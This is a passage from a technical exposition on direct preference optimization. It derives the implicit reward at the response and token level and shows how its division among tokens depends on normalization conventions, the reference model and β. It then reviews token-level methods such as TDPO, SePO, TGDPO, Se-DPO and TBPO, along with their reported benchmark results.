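π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β),

where the sum runs over every possible response. It follows that

R(y) = β log[ π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ] + β log Z.

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z minus β times the divergence of π from π\*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models agree, so π\* maximizes the objective.

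There are far too many responses for us to calculate Z. But Z is the same for every response to the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two returns, so Z cancels. The log-odds that the judge prefers *y* to *y′* are

β log[ π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ] − β log[ π\*(y′) / π_ref(y′) ].

The developer substitutes the model being trained for π\* and adjusts it to make the judge's verdicts as probable as possible. This doesn't require a separate scoring function or reinforcement learning. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward.

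Suppose β = 1 and the reference model generates each of the four toy responses 25% of the time. The trained model then behaves exactly like our toy writer. The implicit rewards of the four responses are 0.76, −1.24, −0.24 and −0.24. Each is 1.24 below that response's true return, because log Z = 1.24.

Rafailov and colleagues acknowledged this shift in 2023. They called two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and showed that equivalent rewards lead to the same preferences and the same best model. They therefore sought only "an arbitrary reward function from the optimal class", and proved that every class contains one of DPO's form. Recovering an arbitrary member of the class is harmless when we treat a response as a single action, because only one number per prompt is missing, which never affects the choice between two responses.

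The DPO tests also concerned complete responses, so they provide no evidence about individual tokens. GPT-4, for example, preferred the DPO model's summary of a Reddit post to a human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained by reinforcement learning.

Each training step in direct preference optimization raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, more strongly when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so every token gets the same weight. When the judge compares AA with AB, the two terms for the opening A cancel. In a model with separate parameters for each prefix, only the second token's probabilities change. The opening token gets credit only through comparisons with responses that start with a different token.

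### The same derivation for tokens

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO again, this time treating each token as a separate action with its own reward. The objective is now the expected sum of r(s, a) − β log[π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] along the response, with γ = 1. Its solution satisfies

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + V\*(s+a)

V\*(s) = β log Σₐ exp( Q\*(s, a)/β )

π\*(a | s) = exp[ (Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)) / β ],

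with V\* equal to zero at the end of the text. This is the soft Bellman equation we used for the toy writer, except that the noise has scale β and each token earns an extra β log π_ref, which penalises tokens that the reference model considers unlikely.

Taking the logarithm of the last line and substituting the first gives

β log[ π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ] = r(s, a) + V\*(s+a) − V\*(s).

The left-hand side is the token's implicit reward. The right-hand side is its true reward plus the change in the value of the prefix. If we add these up along a response, the values of the intermediate prefixes cancel, as they did in the route-choice models, and the sum telescopes to

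Σₜ β log[ π\*(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ] = R(y) − V\*(s₀).

Both responses in a comparison start from the same prompt, so V\*(s₀) cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, just as β log Z did. The two quantities are equal, and the loss function is unchanged. The 2024 derivation therefore gives a new interpretation of models that developers were already training, without changing the training method.

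### Lemma 1 and the level of the logits

Rafailov and colleagues state in Lemma 1 that, under mild assumptions, each reward function r(s, a) corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function Q\*(s, a), and vice versa, when a language model's tokens are the actions. The appendix restates the lemma for "a fixed policy", presumably the reference model, and for a deterministic, tree-shaped process.

The proof first shows that two different rewards cannot have the same Q\*. Working backwards from the end of the text, we come to a first token at which the rewards differ. All later rewards agree, so V\*(s+a) is the same for both, and Q\* must differ at that token. The proof then shows that any table of Q-values comes from some reward, which we can recover by subtracting β log π_ref(a | s) and V(s+a) from each Q-value. The argument relies on a writer never being able to return to an earlier prefix.

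*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) gives a more explicit version. Its Proposition 3.2 provides formulas for converting Q-values to rewards and back, along with the equivalence we met in route choice between token-by-token choices and a logit over whole responses. Converting Q-values to rewards takes little computation, but the computation needed to convert rewards to Q-values grows exponentially with the length of the text.

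Lemma 1 starts from Q-values, but a model's behaviour lets us infer only the differences between Q-values at the same prefix. The lemma therefore doesn't show that a trained model determines its reward. Suppose we treat a language model's token scores, called logits, as Q-values and add 10 to both logits after an opening A. Every probability stays the same, so DPO's loss does too, but the recovered reward for the opening A falls by 10 and the rewards for both tokens that can follow it rise by 10.

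Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge this free parameter and note that the reward recovered from a model's logits may not be smooth or well behaved. They also conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This holds even for a model with random parameters. Economists had found the same problem with choice data, where a reward equal to the log of each choice probability fits any behaviour.

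### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Theorem 1 concerns token rewards that fit the judge's comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues call two token rewards equivalent if they differ by potential shaping. Fix a reference model π_ref and some β > 0. The theorem states that every class of equivalent rewards consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, or with its extension to longer rankings, the Plackett–Luce model, has a representation of the form

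r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) − β log π_ref(a | s)

in the token-level process, where V\* is zero at every terminal state.

The condition about terminal states matters because shaping with a potential that took different values at the ends of AA and AB would change their returns and the judge's preferences between them.

To prove the theorem, we take any reward in the class and calculate V\* by working backwards from the end of the text. Shaping the original reward with the potential V\* then gives a reward of DPO's form, by the equation for a token's implicit reward. So DPO can represent any judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model, whatever token rewards the verdicts are based on.

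By the theorem, every reward has an equivalent of this form, but the equivalent may differ from the reward we started with. If the late split is true, the judge places no value on an opening A by itself, yet we will see that DPO gives it a reward of 0.19 under a uniform reference model. If the early split is true, its true reward is 2, and DPO still gives it 0.19.

Rafailov and colleagues themselves describe the implicit reward as an optimal advantage, meaning the value of a token, including its consequences, relative to the value of the prefix. They add that the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the advantage under the true reward. For example, if the judge only ever compares AA with AB, the data contain no information about the opening, and a model with separate parameters for each prefix would leave the opening's implicit reward at zero. More varied comparisons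 would correct this, but even perfect data would recover only the true advantage, which differs from the true reward by the change in V\*.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* gives a slightly different account, in which each token's log-ratio is a soft Q-value. In the 2024 derivation, the logits are the Q-values and the log-ratio is an advantage. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, call something else a Q-value, namely the sum of the log-ratios from the start of the response up to the current token. Their Proposition 3.1 states that this sum equals

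β log E_ref[ exp( implicit reward of the complete response / β ) ],

where the average is over the ways in which the reference model might complete the text.

The proposition is a useful description of what the numbers mean, but it isn't evidence that they are right. By the rules of probability, averaging π(y)/π_ref(y) over the reference model's completions of a prefix gives π(prefix)/π_ref(prefix) for any two language models, even if π was never trained on comparisons.

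### The convention that picks one reward

Every class of equivalent rewards has infinitely many members, and DPO's form picks out one of them. Since the trained model's probabilities add up to one, its implicit reward r̂ must satisfy

Σₐ π_ref(a | s) exp( r̂(s, a)/β ) = 1

at every prefix. In words, the reference-weighted average of exp(reward/β) is one. Only one member of each class satisfies this condition, because it determines the potentials one by one from the end of the text back to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues had already stated the corresponding condition for whole responses in 2023, where it fixes one number per prompt. Read token by token, it fixes one number per unfinished prefix.

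The corresponding convention in economics gives one reference option zero utility in every state. This rules out no behaviour, but reading the result as a person's valuation assumes that the option is equally valuable to them in every state. DPO's convention likewise rules out no set of preferences, but the same reading assumes that an average involving the reference model's probabilities is the same after every prefix. It is hard to see why a person's tastes would satisfy that condition, since the person may never have encountered the reference model.

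DPO's convention also affects the sign of the rewards. Because the average of the exponentials is one, the average of the implicit rewards under the reference model can't be positive. Rafailov and colleagues show that it equals −β times the divergence of the reference model from the trained one. Wherever training has changed the probabilities, the tokens the reference model generates have negative rewards on average, so a negative reward doesn't by itself show that a token is a mistake.

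### One judge and two reference models

In the toy example with β = 1, if DPO has fitted the judge perfectly, the credit for the opening A is the log of a ratio. The numerator is the average of exp(return) over the reference model's completions of A, and the denominator is the same average over all its responses.

Under a uniform reference model, responses that open with A average (7.39 + 1)/2 = 4.19 and those that open with B average 2.72, so the overall average is 3.46. The credit for opening with A is log(4.19/3.46) = +0.19.

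Now suppose the reference model still chooses each opening half the time, but after an opening A it writes a second A with probability only 0.1. The judge and the four returns are unchanged. The average after an opening A is 0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.64, and the overall average is 2.18. The credit is log(1.64/2.18) = −0.28.

The sign has changed because the new reference model usually follows an opening A with the wrong token. Opening with A is good only if the model is likely enough to continue correctly. With these returns, the credit turns negative when the reference model's probability of a second A falls below about 27%.

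Here are the full sets of token rewards, together with two that use other conventions. All four reproduce every one of the judge's probabilities.

| Convention | Opening A | Opening B | A after A | B after A | Either token after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, uniform reference model | 0.19 | −0.24 | 0.57 | −1.43 | 0 |
| DPO, second A has probability 0.1 | −0.28 | 0.22 | 1.51 | −0.49 | 0 |
| B worth zero everywhere | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
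| Rewards average zero at every prefix | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

With B as the zero option, the opening A gets −1 whatever the reference model is, the same value we found from the writer's choices. A developer who wanted to know whether the opening was a mistake could get a positive, negative or zero answer from the same verdicts.

The choice of β can also change the sign of a token's credit. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment. If we keep the second reference model and lower β from 1 to 0.25, the credit for the opening A rises from −0.28 to +0.13, changing sign when β is about 0.46. The judge's returns stay the same, because we have changed only how far the trained model may move from the reference.

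Proposition 3.2 of Yuan and colleagues shows that the value of a prefix approaches the ordinary average return of the reference model's completions as β grows, and the best return still possible as β approaches zero. In the second case, the token rewards become the optimal advantages that Knox and colleagues studied, so an opening A gets zero and an opening B gets −1. At values of β in between, the token rewards reflect a writer between the reference model and a perfect one.

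Yuan and colleagues argue that a value between the average and the maximum may be more accurate than either, since the average underestimates a step that the model can't yet follow up well and the maximum overestimates it. This may be a good reason to use such a value to choose between solutions. But the value measures how promising an unfinished text is, and we can't use it to work out how much of the final return the judge would assign to each token.

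The reference model can also introduce errors. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) objects that DPO's token rewards depend heavily on how likely the model is to write each token, and that the reference model may add uncertainty and produce outliers. Because the reward uses the logarithm of the reference model's probability, lowering that probability from 0.1% to 0.01% for a rare token raises the token's reward by 2.3β if the trained model's probability stays the same. A small absolute error in a small probability can therefore change the reward more than a real difference in quality does.

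### Using one model for two jobs

In DPO, the reference model serves two purposes. It is the model that the trained model should stay close to, and it determines which of the equivalent rewards we read off. Work on inferring rewards from behaviour shows that we can separate these two purposes.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an expert who maximises reward with a penalty for departing from a reference policy. As a first step, they calculate the log ratio of the expert's probabilities to the reference policy's, which is DPO's implicit reward with β = 1. They then use a second policy, the anchor, to select a reward from the equivalence class, by requiring the average reward under the anchor to have a known value in every state. The anchor plays no part in the expert's objective.

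van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that a condition of this kind leaves exactly one reward. If the anchor always picks the same option and the known value is zero, we get the economists' convention, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) traces to Rust's model of engine replacement. If the anchor picks every option equally often, the rewards at each state must add up to zero. DPO's condition is similar but uses the average of an exponential, so it doesn't belong to this family.

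We can apply their recipe to the toy model trained from a uniform reference. Suppose the anchor always writes B and its reward is zero. For each token, we add its implicit reward to the implicit rewards of the anchor's continuation. This gives 0.19 − 1.43 = −1.24 for an opening A and −0.24 + 0 = −0.24 for an opening B. We then subtract the anchor's value at the prompt, −0.24, and get −1 and 0. With the other reference model, the sums are −0.28 − 0.49 = −0.78 (added before rounding) for A and 0.22 for B, and subtracting the anchor's value again gives −1 and 0.

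So a developer interpreting the tokens of a DPO model doesn't have to accept DPO's convention and could choose an anchor based on knowledge about the judge. For example, van der Laan and colleagues suggest that we might observe some rewards directly for actions drawn from the anchor policy and use their average in each state. For text, judges would have to rate individual steps, and DPO was meant to make such labels unnecessary.

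### An engine in two states

Rawat illustrates the missing levels with a small version of the engine-replacement problem. An engine has either low or high mileage, and the manager can keep or replace it. The mileage corresponds to DPO's prompt and the decision to the response. Rawat sets β to 0.5, chooses the rewards and reference probabilities, calculates the best policy, and then applies DPO's formula to recover the rewards.

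| Mileage | Decision | True reward | Reference probability | Best policy's probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.968 | 0.239 |
| Low | Replace | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.032 | −1.261 |
| High | Keep | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.730 | 0.301 |
| High | Replace | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.270 | −0.399 |

DPO gets the difference in reward between the two decisions right within each state. In both reward columns, keeping the engine earns 1.5 more than replacing it at low mileage and 0.7 more at high mileage. But every implicit reward in the low-mileage state is 0.7609 too low, and every one in the high-mileage state is 0.1008 too high. Preferences between decisions in the same state can't reveal either shift.

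The shifts are large enough to mislead someone who compares the two states. The true reward for keeping a low-mileage engine is five times that for keeping a high-mileage one, but its implicit reward is slightly smaller. Replacement has the same true reward in both states, but its implicit reward is much lower at low mileage.

The economists' convention, which sets the reward for replacement to zero at both mileages, would do better here. Keeping the engine is then worth 1.5 and 0.7, and the gap of 0.8 is correct. This works because replacement has the same true reward at both mileages in Rawat's example. If it didn't, this comparison would be wrong too.

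Rawat's calculation deliberately leaves out the future, so it corresponds to whole responses to two different prompts, or to the last token after two different prefixes. For earlier tokens, comparisons don't determine the differences within a state either. In the toy example, the difference between the two openings is 0.43 under one reference model and −0.51 under the other.

### The experiments of 2024

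Rafailov and colleagues also tested their interpretation on a trained model, Pythia 2.8B, using a standard set of Reddit posts with summaries. With 2.8 billion parameters, the model is tiny by current standards, and the experiments matter mainly as the first evidence for reading DPO token by token.

In the example with the planted salary and job level, the correct summary said that the writer "was offered 38k" for an entry-level job, and the altered one said 250k for a management position. Tokens other than the two errors changed little in colour, and the researchers were encouraged that the model still identified the second error after the first had made the text unusual. In two more examples in the appendix, they planted a "busted knee" in a summary about a runner and an "iPhone" in one about cameras.

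These pictures show that a model trained only on comparisons of whole summaries can react at the place where a false statement appears. This is useful for finding errors, and the training didn't guarantee it. The comparison between "38" and "250" is fairly clean because both follow the same words. A lower implicit reward for "250" means that training made it less likely relative to "38" than it was in the reference model.

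But the same preferences would also fit different token rewards. If we raised the reward for "250" and lowered the reward for the next token by the same amount, the summary's total would not change, but the error would seem to be one token later. In all three examples, the model also gave the correct summary the higher total, and comparisons can confirm that ranking but not the colours. With three selected examples and no count of failures, we can't say how often the method finds an error or how often it marks a correct token as wrong.

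The colours may also highlight different tokens depending on when we stop training. *Se-DPO* tracked the size of each token's implicit reward during a training run and compared it with the final values. The ranking of the tokens gradually approached the final ranking, but the top 20% of tokens at earlier stages had only limited overlap with the final top 20%.

The second experiment of 2024 used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step instead of only one. Rafailov and colleagues had shown that, for a perfectly trained model, the most probable partial text is also the one with the highest sum of the rewards so far, β times the reference model's log-probability, and the value of the prefix reached. Searching by probability should therefore work like searching with a reward model.

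They generated summaries for 256 test posts and asked GPT-4 to compare each with the summary that people had preferred. Keeping five partial texts raised the win rate by 10–15% over keeping one. If these are percentage points and the two sets of results were independent, the standard error would be at most about 4.4 points, less than half the gain. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. The researchers thought the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

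The gain is evidence that the model's probabilities contain information about the quality of a summary. It doesn't help determine how to divide credit among the tokens, because every equivalent reward predicts the same search results.

The most probable response also need not be the one the judge likes best. With our second toy reference model, the trained model writes AA, the judge's favorite, only 17% of the time, and BA and BB 31% each. Training has more than tripled the probability of AA, but a thorough search for the most probable response would still return BA or BB.

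The third result explains why the implicit reward of the preferred responses often falls during DPO training, even as the gap between preferred and rejected responses grows. This had puzzled people who used DPO. Developers commonly train the reference model on the preferred responses first, so these responses resemble what the reference model writes. The earlier formula for the average implicit reward under the reference model implies that the average reward of such text has to fall as the trained model moves away from the reference model. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped this preliminary training, the average showed little trend and the preferred responses kept positive rewards.

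Colouring tokens by the sign of their implicit reward can mislead. A good token in a preferred answer can have a negative implicit reward just because the developer trained the reference model on similar answers. A more informative test of the coloured summaries would be to train from two different reference models on the same comparisons and check whether the planted errors stand out in both.

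## Token-level preference methods and their tests, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, researchers have built new training methods on the token rewards computed from a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). One of the newest, *TLRS-DPO* (2026), splits a response's log-ratio into one term per token and describes each term as the trained model's local deviation from the reference model. This description is accurate and assumes nothing about the judge. Other methods treat some version of a token's log-ratio as its contribution to the judge's preference.

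Comparisons of complete responses don't determine each token's contribution, so each method has to add a normalization, a restriction or new data. A normalization is consistent with any set of comparisons and only sets how each response's return is divided among its tokens. A restriction is a claim about the judge that may be false. New data can settle the division, provided we know what the labellers were rating.

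### One judge and two ways to divide the credit

Token-level direct preference optimization (TDPO), which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a different normalization from DPO. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, set out its objective. At each prefix, the model looks for next-token probabilities π that maximise

E[ A_ref(s, a) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

Here A_ref(s, a) is the advantage of token *a* if the reference model writes the rest, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. At the best π,

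A_ref(s, a) = β log[ π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ] + β KL( π_ref ‖ π ).

The first term is DPO's implicit reward. The second is the same for every token at a prefix, and TDPO sums it along the response. The total for a response is its return minus a constant, so TDPO, like DPO, can fit any Bradley–Terry judge exactly. TDPO's token rewards average zero under the reference model at every prefix. DPO's convention instead constrains the average of an exponential.

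The table below compares the two on the toy example with β = 1. The second reference model writes a second A only 10% of the time after an opening A.

| Method and reference model | Opening A | Opening B | A after A | B after A | Either token after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, uniform | 0.19 | −0.24 | 0.57 | −1.43 | 0 |
| TDPO, uniform | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| DPO, second A rare | −0.28 | 0.22 | 1.51 | −0.49 | 0 |
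| TDPO, second A rare | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

All four rows reproduce the judge's verdicts. But with the second reference model, DPO assigns the lower reward in AB to the second token, while TDPO assigns it to the first.

The trained models also differ. With the uniform reference model, the model trained with DPO opens with A 61% of the time, compared with 50% for the one trained with TDPO. TDPO's estimate of an opening's value assumes that the reference model will finish the text, and the reference model follows a good opening with a poor continuation half the time.

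Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, use DPO's token rewards to choose which tokens to train on. Their method, SePO, trains a small model with DPO and scores every token by its log-ratio. It then keeps the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in each preferred response and the lowest-scoring 30% in each rejected one. Finally, it trains a larger model to raise the average log-probability of the kept tokens from preferred responses relative to those from rejected ones.

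Their Assumption 1, that a response's return is a sum of token rewards, is harmless for text. They then claim in Theorem 1 that DPO gives an optimal estimate of a token reward proportional to the log-ratio. To prove it, they follow the 2024 derivation of Rafailov and colleagues, in which the prefix values cancel over the whole response, and then take the log-ratio itself as the token reward. So DPO recovers the returns up to a constant, but the division of a return among its tokens comes from this last step, which is a normalization.

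That normalization can affect which tokens SePO keeps. Suppose the judge prefers BA and we keep half of its tokens. With the uniform reference model, we keep the second token, because its score of 0 is higher than the first token's −0.24. With the other reference model, the first token scores 0.22, so we keep it instead.

Zhong and colleagues' reinforced token optimization, also from 2024, uses token rewards in a further round of training. Yang and colleagues describe it as combining them with DPO and proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The normalization does no harm here, because this kind of training maximises the total reward. In fact, if we use DPO's implicit reward and keep the same reference model and β, the objective simplifies to

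E[ Σ β log(π_DPO/π_ref) − Σ β log(π/π_ref) ] = −β KL( π ‖ π_DPO ).

Its maximum is the DPO model we started with, so any improvement must come from a different penalty, an additional reward, or that model's failure to fit the preferences well.

### Using token rewards as weights

*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with DPO and then uses its token rewards as weights in a second round of training. If a token's reward in the first model is r̂, its log-ratio gets a weight of 1 + αr̂ in a preferred response and 1 − αr̂ in a rejected one, where α is a positive constant. The weights are meant to strengthen good tokens and weaken bad ones in both responses.

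The weights let the normalization affect what the model writes. In ordinary DPO, the shared opening A cancels when the judge compares AA with AB. In TGDPO with α = 0.5 and a uniform reference model, the opening has a weight of 1.10 in AA and 0.90 in AB, so if the judge prefers AA, the model becomes more likely to open with A. With the second reference model, the weights are 0.86 and 1.14, and the same preference makes that opening less likely.

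For each prefix, the derivation of TGDPO also produces a term that does not cancel between the two responses. Theorem 4.4 justifies dropping these terms because they don't depend on the model in training and don't change which of two models fits a given verdict better. This is right for a single verdict, but a Bradley–Terry judge sometimes gives conflicting verdicts on the same pair, and the fit then settles at particular log-odds. Suppose the judge's log-odds are 1 and the dropped terms add up to 0.5. The remaining terms should then add up to 0.5, but TGDPO fits them to 1. Dropping the terms therefore assumes that they add up to zero, which may be false.

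*Se-DPO* recalculates its weights throughout training. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the prefix terms generally don't cancel and that the objective is an approximation. Under its Proposition 1, the best weight for a token is proportional to the size of its true reward divided by the variance of the error in estimating it. Since the true reward is unknown, the method uses the size of the implicit reward instead. It also uses the reference model's uncertainty at that position as a sign of noise, and a small network combines the two.

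This treats the difference between the implicit reward and the true one as random noise. But part of that difference comes from the normalization and would remain even with perfect data, so averaging can't remove it.

### A preference at every step

Token-level Bregman preference optimization (TBPO), the method in *TokenRatio*, makes a stronger claim about the judge. (Bregman divergences are a family of measures of error, and one of them gives DPO's logistic loss.) Nguyen and colleagues assume that the preference for one response over another is also a preference at each step. At step *t*, the log-odds of preferring the better response's token *a* at prefix *s* to the other response's token *a′* at prefix *s′* are

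S(s, a) − S(s′, a′).

In one version, TBPO-Q, the score S is the expected return from that token onwards if the reference model writes the rest. In the other, TBPO-A, it is the advantage A_ref.

This is a new behavioural assumption, because someone who compares AA with BB says only which complete response is better, not whether an A after an A is better than a B after a B. The toy returns don't determine that either. With a uniform reference model, TBPO-Q implies that the judge would prefer the second A with probability 0.73 under the late split but be indifferent under the early split.

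If we could collect such step-by-step preferences and they followed TBPO-Q's formula, they would be valuable new data, because they would reveal differences between the potentials of different prefixes. Preferences that followed TBPO-A's formula would not reveal these differences, because shaping leaves advantages unchanged. In practice, both versions apply the judgment of the complete response at every step.

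Even if a judge's preferences between complete responses follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the preferences at each step may not. Suppose we multiply the toy returns by five, so that AA is worth 10, AB is worth 0, and BA and BB are each worth 5, and let the reference model write a second A 10% of the time. A response that opens with A then beats one that opens with B about 10.5% of the time. Both versions of TBPO predict 1.8%, because they apply the logistic function to the difference between the expected returns, 1 and 5, instead of averaging the win probabilities over the possible completions.

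TBPO also defines the preference between two partial responses as the product of the preferences at each step so far. This cannot describe a judge who must choose one of the two, because the two probabilities can add up to less than 1. For AA against BB with the original returns, a uniform reference model and the late split, the product is 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.37 for AA and 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.13 for BB, which add up to 0.5. Each token the responses share at the start halves both probabilities, so ten shared tokens would multiply them by 1/1024.

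Because the two tokens follow different prefixes, TBPO includes a correction for the difference. TBPO-Q estimates this correction with a small network, while TBPO-A calculates it from the two models' token probabilities. Theorem 4.3 shows that, with a flexible enough model, minimising the loss gives the best policy for TDPO's objective. This result depends on the step-level preference model. Nguyen and colleagues describe TBPO as a surrogate derived from preferences over complete responses, and don't assume that improving each local decision is always enough.

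A comparison of unfinished responses can be consistent with the judge's preferences if it accounts for how each response could continue. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) score a prefix by the rewards so far plus the value of continuing optimally in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They prove that perfect training on such comparisons would lead to the same policy as DPO. But shaping leaves these comparisons unchanged, as it does with regret, so they would not help us divide the credit among tokens.

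Xiao and colleagues don't have judgments of prefixes either. Their method, POET, cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and keeps the original verdict. This assumes that the verdict still holds after the cut. They checked this assumption by having a language model finish the shortened responses and a reward model score the results. The ranking stayed the same for 91.4% to 98.5% of pairs, depending on the setting. This supports using the original verdicts as training labels, but it doesn't measure the value of individual tokens.

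### Token rewards from right and wrong answers

For math problems, developers often know only whether the final answer is right. Yuan and colleagues (2024) train a model so that its implicit reward for a complete solution predicts whether the answer is right, then add up the token rewards within each step. As in DPO, a normalization determines how the reward is divided among tokens.

When the labels describe single solutions, however, DPO's convention also becomes a restriction. There is no second response to cancel an unknown constant, so the total log-ratio has to equal the log-odds that the solution is correct. With β = 1, consider a problem that the reference model solves 90% of the time. The trained model's probabilities must add up to one, so it can raise all the correct solutions by a factor of at most 1/0.9 = 1.11. That corresponds to a 53% chance of being correct, although they are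 all correct. For a problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time, the factor could be 100. A correct solution to the easy problem would get a total reward of at most about 0.1, while a correct solution to the hard one could get 4.6.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, object that adding up step scores gives every step equal credit for the outcome. They assume instead that a solution is correct exactly when none of its steps contains an error. The model gives each prefix a probability pₜ of containing an error, and the prediction for the whole solution is a weighted average,

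p̂ = Σₜ wₜ pₜ, with wₜ proportional to exp(pₜ/α).

A small α puts most of the weight on the prefixes that look worst. Taking the largest pₜ instead, the more obvious choice, failed in preliminary experiments because the model learned to evaluate only the complete solution and gave all earlier prefixes an uninformative value.

Theorem 3.1 shows that for a small enough α, only the correct prefix labels minimise the expected loss. This result identifies errors, not the judge's rewards, and it depends on two restrictions. The first is that a wrong step must always lead to a wrong final answer, which is false when two mistakes cancel out. The second is that every error-free prefix must sometimes lead to a correct solution. If the model always followed a sound opening with the same mistake, it would be impossible to tell from the outcomes whether the mistake was in the opening or the next step.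 Long prefixes rarely occur twice in real data, so in practice the method also needs the network to generalise across similar steps in different solutions.

### More detailed judgments

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *2D-DPO*, collect new data by having GPT-4 score every sentence of a response for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. They weight the tokens in each sentence by a weighted average of its scores. They also pair the best sentences of the preferred response with the worst sentences of the rejected one and fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each pair. The scores distinguish between sentences, but every token within a sentence gets the same weight. We also have to assume that the scores measure what the original judge cared about.

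*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) divides a step's reward among its tokens, adjusting each token's share according to how strongly it influences that reward. The method uses the size of the influence, but the paper also discusses using its sign, which would penalise tokens that lower the step's reward. We cannot choose between these rules from the step's reward alone.

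Another approach is to change as little of the text as possible. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2025) presents DPO-BMC, in which a language model edits the rejected response, using the preferred one as a guide. The method then trains on the rejected response and its edited version, giving extra weight to the tokens that differ.

These pairs are much easier to interpret than two unrelated responses, but we can credit the edited token with the whole difference only if the words after it have the same reward in both versions. Suppose we change "Paris" to "Lyon" in "The capital of France is Paris, which lies on the Seine." The words after the edit stay the same but also become false, since Lyon isn't on the Seine, so the judge's preference reflects both errors.

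### Whether the trained models write better

Most experiments test whether a method improves final responses. *Se-DPO* tested this mainly on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In both, the tested model responds to a set of instructions, and a language model compares its answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards. The model trained on about 60,000 pairs of its own responses, ranked by a reward model. "Fixed weights" is a version of *Se-DPO* that calculates the weights once, early in training.

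| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Fixed weights | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| TGDPO | 42.5% | 40.5% | 7.9 |
| *Se-DPO* | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

*Se-DPO* clearly wins on the first two tests but clearly loses on MT-Bench, which rates each answer. The figures for DPO and TGDPO are identical to those in the earlier TGDPO paper.

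Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on versions of UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, and reported average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. With Llama, TBPO-A scored 70.5 and TBPO-Q 70.4, against 67.9 for TDPO and 66.2 for DPO. Removing the correction for different prefixes lowered TBPO's score to 68.4. With Mistral, TBPO-Q scored 61.0, DPO 59.3 and TDPO 58.4. The two versions of TBPO make different assumptions about preferences, and their nearly equal scores with Llama don't favor either assumption.

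In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, cutting responses to equal length raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.9% to 24.7% for a Mistral model and from 16.9% to 28.4% for a Llama 3 model. For a stronger Llama 3 model, the length-adjusted rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the unadjusted rate fell by 5 points and the Arena-Hard win rate fell by 7.

Zhu and colleagues trained models with TGDPO using token rewards from two different DPO models, which had won 34.8% and 41.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The resulting models won 42.8% and 43.9% respectively, and both won 34.3% on Arena-Hard. The method is evidently robust to the quality of its token rewards, so good final responses are weak evidence that those rewards are accurate.

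Results from 2024 were mixed. SePO improved all five models that Yang and colleagues tested. With LLaMA2-Chat-13B, it won 15.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 13.5% for DPO and 12.0% for the original model. On mathematics and coding, however, it beat the other methods in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on selected tokens interrupts the chain of reasoning. In the 2D-DPO experiments with Llama 3 8B, scoring each sentence achieved 27.0% on Arena-Hard, compared with 25.9% for DPO and 23.4% for TDPO, with margins of error of about two points. TDPO also scored below DPO with the study's other model, so the benefit of its token-level terms seems to depend on the setting.

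### Why inaccurate token rewards can still help

A developer may not care whether the token rewards divide credit correctly. If they differ from the true rewards only by potential shaping, the best response stays the same, and a convenient division can make that response much easier to find.

For example, on the late split, a learner that considers only the next token's reward has no reason to prefer A as its opening. If the rewards were optimal advantages, the same learner would find AA without planning, even if the judge placed no value on either opening by itself.

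This defence works for reinforced token optimization, where training maximises the sum of the rewards. It doesn't directly cover SePO, TGDPO or Se-DPO, which select or weight tokens, because a weighted sum of token rewards is no longer the return. The case for those methods has to depend on their experimental results, which are often good.

### Whether the rewards rank responses correctly

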